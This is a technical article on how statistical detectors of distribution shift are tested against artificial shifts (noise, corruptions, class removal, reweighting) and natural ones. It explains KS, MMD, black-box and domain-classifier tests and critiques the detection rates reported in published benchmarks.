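# Artificial and natural distribution shifts as tests of shift detectors

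## What does a shift detector do, and how is it scored?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A shift detector is a statistical procedure that looks for such a difference. It compares a sample of the first data, from the source distribution p, with a sample of the second, from the target distribution q, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no outcome labels for the target sample.

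To measure how well a detector works, researchers need data that they know contains a shift. Most create an artificial shift by adding noise to held-out data, removing a class or changing the mix of groups. Natural shifts come from comparing data collected in different hospitals, years or countries. Results on the two kinds are comparable only if it is clear what the detector computed and how its successes were counted.

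### Monitoring a classifier without labels

Some software grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained such a classifier on images from many hospitals. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with referable disease that it caught, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. A clinic that mainly serves the group at the bottom of that range would miss far more cases than expected from the overall validation figure.

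If the clinic had expert diagnoses for its own patients, it could measure the drop directly. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels are often late, expensive or missing. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Even if the labels take six months, the images arrive every day, and a detector can compare them with the validation images straight away.

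Formally, the detector runs a two-sample test of a null hypothesis against an alternative:

H0: p(x) = q(x)  
H1: p(x) ≠ q(x)

Here x is the input without its label y. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The analyst first picks a significance level α, usually 0.05, and then computes a test statistic, a single number that grows as the two samples diverge. The third step is to compute the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if H0 were true. If the p-value is below α, the analyst rejects H0 and the detector reports a shift.

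Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real shift. The false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted target samples that trigger an alarm, and in a valid test it is at most α. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of shifted target samples that trigger an alarm. It has no guaranteed minimum and depends on the shift, the sample size and the detector, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has shifted when the sample is small.

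Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that ran an independent test every week would get two or three false alarms a year if no shift occurred.

### Choosing a representation

Classical two-sample tests work on one variable at a time, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Many detectors therefore have two stages. They first convert each input into a shorter list of numbers, the representation, and then run a test on those numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, the standard benchmark of this design, compared several representations on small images:

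- the raw pixels, as a baseline;
- principal components, the directions along which the source data vary most;
- sparse random projections, which are cheap random mixtures of the pixels;
- the compressed code from an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image down and tries to rebuild it (they used both trained and untrained ones);
- the outputs of the classifier already in use.

The projections, components and codes had 32 dimensions, and the classifier outputs had one number per class.

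Any such compression maps many different inputs to the same representation, so p and q can differ while the distribution of the representation stays the same. The second stage then can't detect the shift. Rabanser and colleagues guessed that this would be rare unless an adversary arranged it.

It is easy to construct a shift that one detector catches and another misses. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took two chest X-ray classifiers and moved their internal representations in directions that the final layer ignores, which left every output unchanged to within 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. A test on principal components of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six of these interventions, while a test on five of the classifier's outputs raised none. Both results were correct, because the internal representation had shifted and the outputs had not.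 A detection rate therefore applies to a test used on a particular representation.

### The tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one continuous variable. Its statistic is

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

where F_p(z) is the share of source values at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share for the target. If 30% of source images get a disease score below 0.2 and 50% of target images do, the gap at that point is 0.20, and Z is the largest gap anywhere on the scale.

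Running a separate test on each of K variables raises the chance of a false alarm. Thirty-two independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction therefore rejects H0 only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α however the variables depend on one another, but it makes shifts harder to detect. By the usual large-sample approximation, with 200 images on each side, a single KS test at the 5% level needs a gap of about 0.14. With the correction, the required gap rises to about 0.17 for ten classifier outputs and about 0.23 for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image.

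Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the dimensions jointly. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the source average and the target average that any function in a chosen smooth class can produce. In practice, analysts compute its square from pairwise similarities. For m source points x and n target points x′, the unbiased estimate is

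MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The kernel k measures how similar two points are. Rabanser and colleagues used k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance in the pooled data. MMD² is large when points are more similar to others in their own sample than to points in the other sample.

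With a Gaussian kernel like this one, the true MMD is zero only if p = q. But with a polynomial kernel of degree two, as Gretton and colleagues note, it is also zero for two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails.

A permutation test then gives the p-value. The analyst pools the two samples, reshuffles them into two random groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. Under H0 the source and target labels are arbitrary, so the real statistic should look like one of the shuffled ones. Badea and colleagues compared two samples of 200 images each and reshuffled them 999 times. If b of the shuffled statistics were at least as large as the real one, the p-value was (1 + b)/1000, so it could not fall below 0.001. The method is slow on large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues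 stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 target samples.

Black box shift detection (BBSD) uses the deployed classifier as the representation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the method with a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of X-rays for months and then flags 5% one week in January. Since the classifier is the same, the change must come from its inputs.

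Their theory covers the case where the class proportions change but each class looks the same as before. Then a patient with true class y has the same chance as before of receiving the prediction ŷ, and the overall share of each prediction in the target data is

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Suppose that the source data contain every class in the target, and that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes) is invertible. Then only one set of class proportions q(y) can produce a given set of prediction shares q(ŷ). So q(y) = p(y) if and only if q(ŷ) = p(ŷ), and with enough data, a test on the predictions is as good as a test on the unseen labels. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but it can't confuse two classes completely, because patients could then move from one class to the other without changing the predictions.

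There are two versions. The hard version keeps only the predicted class and applies Pearson's chi-squared test to a table with two rows (source and target) and C columns (the classes):

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

O is the observed count in a cell, and E is the count expected if both rows had the same proportions. Under H0, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. A large X² means the mix of predictions has changed. The soft version keeps the probability the classifier assigns to each class and runs a KS test with Bonferroni correction on each of the C columns, so it can detect a loss of confidence that doesn't change any predictions. In their experiments, Rabanser and colleagues found that the soft version also worked on many of the shifts they tried that the theory doesn't cover.

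A domain classifier learns the difference directly. The analyst labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, trains a classifier f on part of the pooled data, and measures its accuracy on the n held-out points zᵢ with labels lᵢ:

acc = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(zᵢ) = lᵢ]

If p = q, the two groups are indistinguishable, so the number of correct answers follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution. Accuracy reliably above one half is therefore evidence of shift.

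Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the detection rate when the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution:

detection rate ≈ Φ( [ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2] / √(¼ − ε²) )

If the classifier is right 60% of the time, the chance of detecting a shift at α = 0.05 is about 22% with 20 held-out points, 64% with 100 and nearly 100% with 1,000. Training the classifier also uses target data, whereas BBSD needs none for training, so this detector is a poor choice when there are few target images.

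### Which changes a detector can find

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between input and label, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). The usual clinical example is a change in patient demographics. Label shift changes how common each class is but not the distribution of inputs within each class, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example.

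Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups g and leaves the data within each group alone:

p(x) = Σ_g p(g) p(x | g) becomes q(x) = Σ_g q(g) p(x | g)

These categories overlap. Label shift is a subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes, and an influx of older patients can be both a covariate shift and a subpopulation shift. Rejecting p(x) = q(x) shows only that the distribution of inputs has changed, and identifying the kind of shift requires further assumptions.

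Label shift, like covariate shift, normally changes p(x). For example, sick and healthy patients produce different images, so a change in the proportion of sick patients changes the distribution of images. BBSD uses this change to detect label shift without labels. The claim by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, that covariate shift is the only kind identifiable without labels is therefore too strong if taken literally.

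A label-free detector cannot detect concept drift that changes p(y | x) but leaves p(x) alone. For example, a new guideline might lower the threshold for diagnosing a disease. The same patients would send the same images, but some of the correct labels would be different. Every quantity computed from x, including the classifier's output, would keep its old distribution, so the detector would raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate, whatever representation it uses and however much data it has.

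Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested a version of this case on five families of data streams in which p(x) was fixed by design. Tests on single features detected nothing in four of the families, and the detection in the fifth was an artefact of the stream generator. Kernel and projection tests detected the drift in all five, but they used the class label as well as the features, so their success is consistent with the limit.

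Shift detection also differs from out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether a single input is implausible under the source distribution. In the retinal example, suppose a clinic sends images from only one of the ethnic groups in the validation data. Each image on its own looks like many that the developers have already seen, so an outlier detector should not flag any of them. Koch and colleagues argue that the shift exists only at the level of the batch. Conversely, three ruined scans among a thousand good ones are obvious outliers but barely change the distribution.

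### What a benchmark has to fix

To interpret a detection rate, readers need to know the source and target samples, the sample size n, the significance level, the number of repeats and the result of a no-shift control. The control runs the same detector on target samples drawn from the source distribution.

A useless detector can look perfect if it isn't also tested on unaltered data. Pullu and colleagues applied per-column KS tests to a table of shopping data with 137.5 million rows, part of which they had altered. The tests raised an alarm at every altered position and every unaltered one. Columns that behaved like identification numbers differed between the reference sample and the current sample regardless of what the researchers injected.

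Four of the image studies above all use α = 0.05 but differ in most other respects.

| Study | Target sample size | What the rate averages over | No-shift control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 10 to 10,000 | 5 random splits per setting, then pooled across settings | Unshifted test data |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 10, 20 or 50 | 100 random target sets | Unshifted samples, used to set the alarm threshold |
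| Koch and colleagues | 10 to 500 | Repeated draws from source and target | Repeated draws from the source only |
| Badea and colleagues | 200 | 30 image conditions on each of 2 models, one test each | 30 unshifted windows per model |

The third column matters because the same score can mean different things in different papers. A score of 0.50 from Ginsberg and colleagues means that the detector caught one particular shift in 50 of 100 attempts. The same score from Badea and colleagues would mean that the detector caught half of a list of different image alterations.

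The number of runs matters just as much. Suppose a benchmark tests a shift 30 times at a 5% false-alarm rate and the detector raises 3 alarms. Its detection rate is 0.10, double the false-alarm rate, but even with no shift, the binomial distribution gives a 19% chance of 3 or more alarms. The exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 0.02 to 0.27, so the result is compatible with a detector that finds nothing or one that finds the shift a quarter of the time. Five alarms would be more convincing, since chance alone produces 5 or more in only 1.6% of such experiments.

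A detector that raises an alarm in 21 of 30 runs is clearly responding to something, but its alarm rate of 0.70 still has a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.85. If a second detector raises an alarm in 15 of 30 runs on separate samples, the gap of 20 percentage points is too small to rank the two with confidence. Running both on the same samples and comparing them run by run can give a more precise comparison.

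No-shift controls have the same weakness. Badea and colleagues got 1 or 2 false alarms in each set of 30 unshifted windows, close to the nominal 5%. Their exact interval for 2 out of 30 runs from 0.8% to 22.1%, so that result is also consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of 15%. Estimating a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 runs.

This arithmetic assumes 30 independent repeats of one experiment, but published rates often don't come from such repeats. The rates that Rabanser and colleagues report for each type of shift are almost all multiples of 1/30, which fits two datasets, three affected fractions (the share of the target sample that they altered) and five random splits. A rate of 0.33 could then mean that the detector always caught the shift when it affected all of the data and never when it affected less, or that it caught the shift a third of the time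 regardless of the fraction. The splits also draw on the same pool of images, so the binomial interval may well understate the uncertainty.

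## How are artificial shifts injected into held-out data?

Researchers who create a shift can repeat a test as often as they like. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) ran every setting of its benchmark 100 times and repeated the whole process five times. Researchers also know exactly what they changed and can adjust its strength to find when a detector starts to fail. A comparison of two hospitals also allows repeated sampling, but the difference between them has a fixed size and usually several causes.

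Injecting shifts only works if the held-out data match the source data beforehand. They don't match in the original version of MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in its training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their experiments with injected shifts use fresh random splits, which avoid this problem.

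Every recipe below either edits samples or changes which samples enter the target.

### Editing a fraction of the samples

Let r be the distribution of edited samples. If the researcher edits a random fraction δ of the target, then

q = (1 − δ)p + δr

Severity determines how far r lies from p, and δ determines how much of r enters the target. For any single variable, the difference between the cumulative distributions is

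F_q(z) − F_p(z) = δ[F_r(z) − F_p(z)]

The true KS gap is δ times the gap between clean and edited samples, so it cannot exceed δ. The squared MMD scales with δ². Reducing δ from 1 to 0.1 therefore cuts the KS gap by a factor of 10 and the squared MMD by a factor of 100.

A small target sample may contain no edited images. If δ = 0.1, a random sample of ten images has a 35% chance of containing none. If a detector raises no alarm on such a sample, the benchmark still counts a miss, even though raising no alarm is correct for those ten images.

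Editing the inputs doesn't change the labels, so q(y) = p(y). Researchers usually call the result covariate shift, but the term is only approximately right because editing can also change the relation between input and label. For example, enough noise turns a clear 3 into an image that could be a 3 or an 8.

**Gaussian noise.** The recipe adds an independent random number to every pixel:

x̃ = x + σz, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

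Rabanser and colleagues used σ = 1, 10 and 100 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Their paper doesn't state whether pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, as image files normally store it, or from 0 to 1, as many programs rescale it. The 0-to-255 scale is much more likely, because on the 0-to-1 scale even σ = 1 would obscure any picture, yet their detectors raised almost no alarms at that setting. On the 0-to-255 scale, σ = 1 is invisible and σ = 100 is severe.

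**Rotation, translation and zoom.** Rabanser and colleagues combined random versions of all three at matched strengths:

| Strength | Rotation | Translation along each axis | Zoom in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10° | 5% | 10% |
| Medium | 40° | 20% | 20% |
| Large | 90° | 40% | 40% |

Wijaya and colleagues added shear and mirror-image flips.

**Adversarial changes.** The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) looks for a small edit that makes a classifier f more wrong. It computes how the classifier's loss L would respond to a change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

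x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attack changes each pixel by at most ε, so a person may see no difference. The changes are tailored to a particular classifier. If a BBSD detector tests that same classifier's outputs, the attack has changed the images in just the way the detector is sensitive to, so a good score may not mean that it will detect shifts that weren't designed to affect the classifier.

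In tabular data, the researcher has to choose which columns to edit as well as which rows. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, built 19 shifts on 21 tabular classification datasets. They added a small or medium amount of noise to either 50% or 100% of the numeric columns in either 50% or 100% of the rows. They also ran two adversarial attacks on 25% or 50% of the rows, both of which need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

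### The ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C corruptions

Many benchmarks take their corruptions from a ready-made collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the result ImageNet-C and made a version for CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions fall into four families:

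- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the graininess that comes from counting few photons) and impulse noise (random extreme pixels);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 main kinds of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. Corruptions also vary randomly within a severity. For example, every foggy image gets its own cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra kinds (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers can tune a model without using the main 15.

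They built all of this to test classifiers, and their score reflects that. For a corruption c, they add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = Σₛ Eₛ,c / Σₛ Eₛ,c(AlexNet)

Some benchmarks divide a classifier's error by a baseline's because corruptions at the same severity aren't equally hard. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Shift detectors have no such baseline, so a detection rate "at severity 3" averages over shifts of quite different sizes.

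Severity also depends on image size. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which lists the noise settings for small and large images. The comparison below shows these settings on the 0-to-255 scale alongside the three levels that Rabanser and colleagues used, assuming those levels are on that scale too.

| Source of the noise | Standard deviation, mildest to strongest |
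|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 1, 10, 100 |
| CIFAR-10-C settings (images up to 32 pixels wide) | 10, 15, 20, 23, 26 |
| ImageNet-C settings (images over 64 pixels wide) | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 |

The medium noise that Rabanser and colleagues use is about as strong as the mildest in CIFAR-10-C, and their small noise is ten times weaker than anything in either collection. Their large noise on CIFAR-10 is four times as strong as the strongest in CIFAR-10-C. Two papers can therefore both report results for "Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10" while testing noise levels that hardly overlap.

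For some corruptions, severity levels differ in the kind of distortion as well as the amount. In the yamle code for elastic distortion of 32-pixel images, severity 1 moves three anchor points by up to 2.6 pixels without warping the image locally. Severity 5 adds local warping but moves the anchor points by at most 1 pixel. A detector that responds mainly to movement of the whole image could therefore do worse as severity rises.

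CIFAR-10-C remains a standard choice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, used it to test whether classifiers stay calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. They argue that distribution shifts mostly alter high-frequency patterns, which are the fine details that change from one pixel to the next. This fits noise, blur and pixelation, but the brightness corruption brightens every pixel by the same amount and leaves the fine detail almost unchanged. Their claim is therefore better read as a description of many corruptions than of shifts in general.

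Researchers who use these collections for shift detection should also keep track of which images they contain, because every corruption is applied to the same photographs. If the clean photographs serve as the source sample, each target image is a corrupted copy of a source image, which violates the usual tests' assumption that the two samples are independent. Pooling the five severities would put five versions of each photograph into the target.

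### What else the editing changes

An edit often changes the data in ways other than the one it is named for. A detector can respond to these side effects instead of the intended change, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it detects real noise or real camera movement.

Gaussian noise with an average of zero can still brighten an image when pixel values are clipped. The ImageNet-C code sets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. On a black background, this removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the average brightness of a black pixel rises by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 100, the background of an MNIST digit becomes visibly lighter, by about 40 grey levels.

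Black pixels have a second effect, even when the noise is weak. Some edge pixels are black in every MNIST image, so their source value is always 0. After noise and clipping, half of the edited values are above 0, so the KS gap at such a pixel is δ/2, however small σ is. The gap would be the same without clipping, because half of the edited values would be negative. If the software rounds to whole grey levels, noise with σ = 1 still gives a gap of 0.31δ.

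By contrast, the brightness of a pixel in a colour photograph might vary across images with a standard deviation of 60. Adding noise with σ = 1 raises this only to 60.008. The same noise can therefore be easy to detect from the raw pixels of MNIST and close to impossible to detect from those of CIFAR-10, for reasons unrelated to how strong it looks. Shot noise doesn't have this effect, because its size depends on the pixel's brightness and a black pixel stays black.

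Tables with whole-number columns have the same weakness. Suppose 40% of the rows in a column hold the value 2. Even slight continuous noise pushes half of those values just below 2, which opens a gap of 0.20 if the noise affects every row. Rounding the noisy values back to whole numbers, or adding noise only to columns that were already continuous, would avoid this.

Rotation, translation and zoom can smooth an image as well as changing its geometry. For example, a 5% translation moves a 28-pixel image by 1.4 pixels, so the new pixels don't line up with the old ones and the software has to estimate their values. Linear interpolation computes each as 0.6 times one old pixel plus 0.4 times its neighbour. If the old pixels carry independent noise, this averaging reduces the noise variance to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of its original value, or to 0.27 if the image moves by that amount along both axes.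 The software must also fill the strip that the image has left behind. Black filling blends into the black background of MNIST images but puts a hard-edged bar into a colour photograph.

File formats also leave traces in the data. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so, as they note, an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. JPEG splits an image into 8-by-8 blocks, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Zhang and colleagues use this rounding deliberately to filter out fine detail. In a detection benchmark, the rounding would affect every corrupted image. Running a detector on clean images saved again with the same settings would show how often compression alone triggers an alarm.

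The frost corruption in the yamle code lays random crops from a few stock pictures of frost over each image. The file list contains six pictures, but the code can only pick from the first five. A domain classifier with enough training data could learn to recognise those five pictures, which would not help it detect frost on a real camera lens.

### Removing a class

Class knock-out leaves the samples unedited and removes some of them. Suppose that class 0 makes up a share π of N held-out images, and the researcher removes a random fraction δ of that class. There are then πN(1 − δ) images of class 0 left, out of N(1 − δπ) images in total. The new share is

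q(0) = π(1 − δ)/(1 − δπ)

The share of each of the other classes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δπ). With ten equal classes, π = 0.1, so the share of class 0 falls from 0.1 to 0.1(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.1δ).

Here δ is a fraction of one class, while for noise it is a fraction of the whole target. The same value means very different things:

| δ | Images that noise alters | Images that knock-out removes | Share of class 0 after knock-out |
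|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10% | 0% |

Removing class 0 completely cannot produce a KS gap above 0.10 in any representation, because it moves only a tenth of the probability. Adding noise to every image can produce a larger gap. A benchmark that averages results by δ across both types of shift, as one of the summaries in Rabanser and colleagues does, therefore groups shifts of unequal size.

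The size of the shift also depends on which class the researcher removes. Rabanser and colleagues chose class 0. Wijaya and colleagues removed the largest class by default, and one of their datasets has only three classes. If these are equally common, removing half of one class's examples cuts its share from 33% to 20%.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt removed 25% or 40% of the majority class. In three of their datasets, the minority class makes up less than 0.7% of the rows. With a minority of 0.7%, removing 40% of the majority discards almost 40% of the data but lowers the majority's share only from 99.3% to 98.8%.

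Random removal doesn't change the distribution within each class, so knock-out produces exact label shift. This satisfies the central assumption of BBSD's theory, and it introduces no traces of clipping or interpolation. But the test is narrow. When the share of pneumonia cases rises in a real clinic, the patients may also be older or sicker than before, which would change the images within each class too.

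Researchers also combine knock-out with editing. In one mixture, Rabanser and colleagues applied medium image changes to half of the target and used δ to control only the removal of class 0. In another, the target contained only zeros, and δ controlled how many of them had image changes. Removing the other nine classes is already a huge shift, so the second mixture isn't mild even at δ = 0.1.

### Changing the mix of groups

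Knock-out is a special case of subpopulation reweighting, which gives each group g a new weight v_g in the target and leaves the data within the group unchanged. To draw each target sample, the researcher picks a group with probability v_g and then a random held-out sample from that group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 held-out patients are over 65, and the target should be half over 65. A target of 400 can use each older patient once, but a target of 1,000 needs 500 older patients, so some must appear more than once. Because the copies are identical, they inflate the similarity within the target sample and therefore the MMD. A detector could then raise an alarm because of the copies rather than the patients' ages.

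Selection can also work without named groups. If each sample x enters the target with probability a(x), then

q(x) = a(x)p(x)/A

where A is the average of a(x) over the source. As long as a depends only on the inputs, this is covariate shift in the strict sense. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used two selection rules of this kind. One makes rows less likely to enter the further they lie from the average row, and the other makes rows with low feature values less likely to enter. They also tried keeping only the half of the rows closest to the minority class, a rule that uses the labels. For their over-sampling shift, they replaced half of the rows with new ones interpolated between existing rows. That brings back the problem of edited data, since interpolation can produce a household with 1.5 children.

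Wijaya and colleagues removed samples by attribute from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated pictures in which the generating program records the size, position or colour of each object. Their example is removing every picture of a red object. They call this "concept shift", but it is subpopulation reweighting with colours as the groups and one colour's weight set to zero. It is unrelated to concept drift, the change in p(y | x) that no label-free detector can find.

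The generated pictures cover all combinations of the attributes, so removing the red objects barely changes the mix of shapes and sizes. A classifier that only has to recognise shape and size could give the same mix of outputs before and after, leaving little for a BBSD detector to detect. In ordinary photographs, removing red objects would remove more fire engines than bicycles, so the class mix would shift too, and the detector might well pick up the change.

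Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, went furthest with real images. They started from ImageNet's detailed classes and merged similar ones into superclasses, so that the classifier has to recognise a dog and not a particular breed. They then divided the original classes within each superclass at random between source and target. A model might see only poodles and terriers in training and only Dalmatians in testing, with "dog" the correct answer throughout. The four benchmark tasks differ in how broad the superclasses are:

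| Task | Superclasses | Original classes in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

The researchers couldn't take the superclasses directly from WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet, because it groups words by meaning, so an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" even though they look nothing alike. They rearranged the hierarchy by hand and then tested people on the result. People lost only a little accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses, while standard classifiers mostly lost more than 30%.

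BREEDS, like ImageNet-C, was built to test classifiers, but its construction has clear advantages for testing shift detectors. Santurkar and colleagues chose this design because synthetic edits and newly collected data can both introduce unplanned differences. In BREEDS the images are unedited, both samples come from the same collection, and the mix of superclasses stays fixed. However, changing the subclasses also changes the backgrounds. If one breed of dog mostly appears in snow, a detector may respond to the snow rather than the breed.

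The split is also the most extreme form of reweighting, since every group has a weight of zero in either the source or the target. A real clinic or shop rarely loses all its familiar groups at once. Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder version in which source and target contain the same subclasses in different proportions. This version is more useful for testing detectors because the researcher can change the weights a few percentage points at a time.

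## What have detectors scored on injected noise, corruptions and class removal?

Much of the later work on shift detectors follows the protocol of Rabanser and colleagues. They split MNIST into 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10 into 40,000, 10,000 and 10,000. They fitted the classifier and the other representations to the training images, injected a shift into the test images only, and compared between 10 and 10,000 test images with the validation images. They applied noise and image transformations at three severities, and the affected fraction δ was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They ran every setting on five random splits and reported the share of runs in which the detector found a shift at α = 0.05.

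### Scores by representation

The table gives detection rates averaged over both datasets and all ten types of artificial shift, for different target sample sizes n.

| Representation | Test | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs, soft (BBSD) | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
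| Trained autoencoder | KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sparse random projections | KS | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Principal components | KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Classifier predictions, hard (BBSD) | Chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Soft BBSD scored highest at every sample size. Its lead was clear at n = 1,000, but at n = 10,000 it was only two points ahead of an untrained autoencoder, a difference of about six runs if each average covers 300 runs. Keeping only the predicted class lowered the score considerably, probably because many shifts change the classifier's confidence more than they change its decisions.

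The ranking also depends on the test. With MMD at n = 1,000, the untrained autoencoder was best at 0.61, and the soft classifier outputs were worst at 0.50. The result therefore applies to classifier outputs combined with separate KS tests, and doesn't show that these outputs are the best representation for every test.

### Scores by shift type

Rabanser and colleagues also broke down the results by shift for the best representation under each test. "Image change" means rotation, translation and zoom combined.

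| Shift | BBSD with KS, n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
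| Large image change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Class knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Only zeros, with medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BBSD raised an alarm on small noise in only about 3 of 30 runs, even with 10,000 images, which is few enough that they could all be false alarms. It detected a target set containing only zeros in every run with 20 or more images.

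A simple calculation suggests that the detector does not work most of the time, despite its knock-out rate of 0.70. With an accurate classifier, removing all of class 0 produces a KS gap of about 0.10 in the classifier's output for that class, removing half produces a gap of about 0.047, and removing a tenth produces a gap of 0.009. The next table compares these gaps with the one that ten Bonferroni-corrected KS tests need to detect a shift, using all 10,000 validation images as the source sample.

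| n | Gap needed | Values of δ with a large enough gap | Expected detection rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.124 | None | about 0 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The match is close. With 10,000 images, BBSD probably detects the removal of half a class or more nearly every time and almost never detects the removal of a tenth. The score is 0.70 mostly because two of the three chosen values of δ were large enough to detect.

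Averaged over all shift types, BBSD's detection rate at n = 100 was 0.25 for δ = 0.1, 0.53 for δ = 0.5 and 0.64 for δ = 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better for δ = 0.1. That makes sense for badly damaged images, but not for knock-out, which leaves no unusual images to find.

They describe detection rates above 0.5 as "better than chance", but that threshold is too high. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a detection rate of 0.25 is far above chance.

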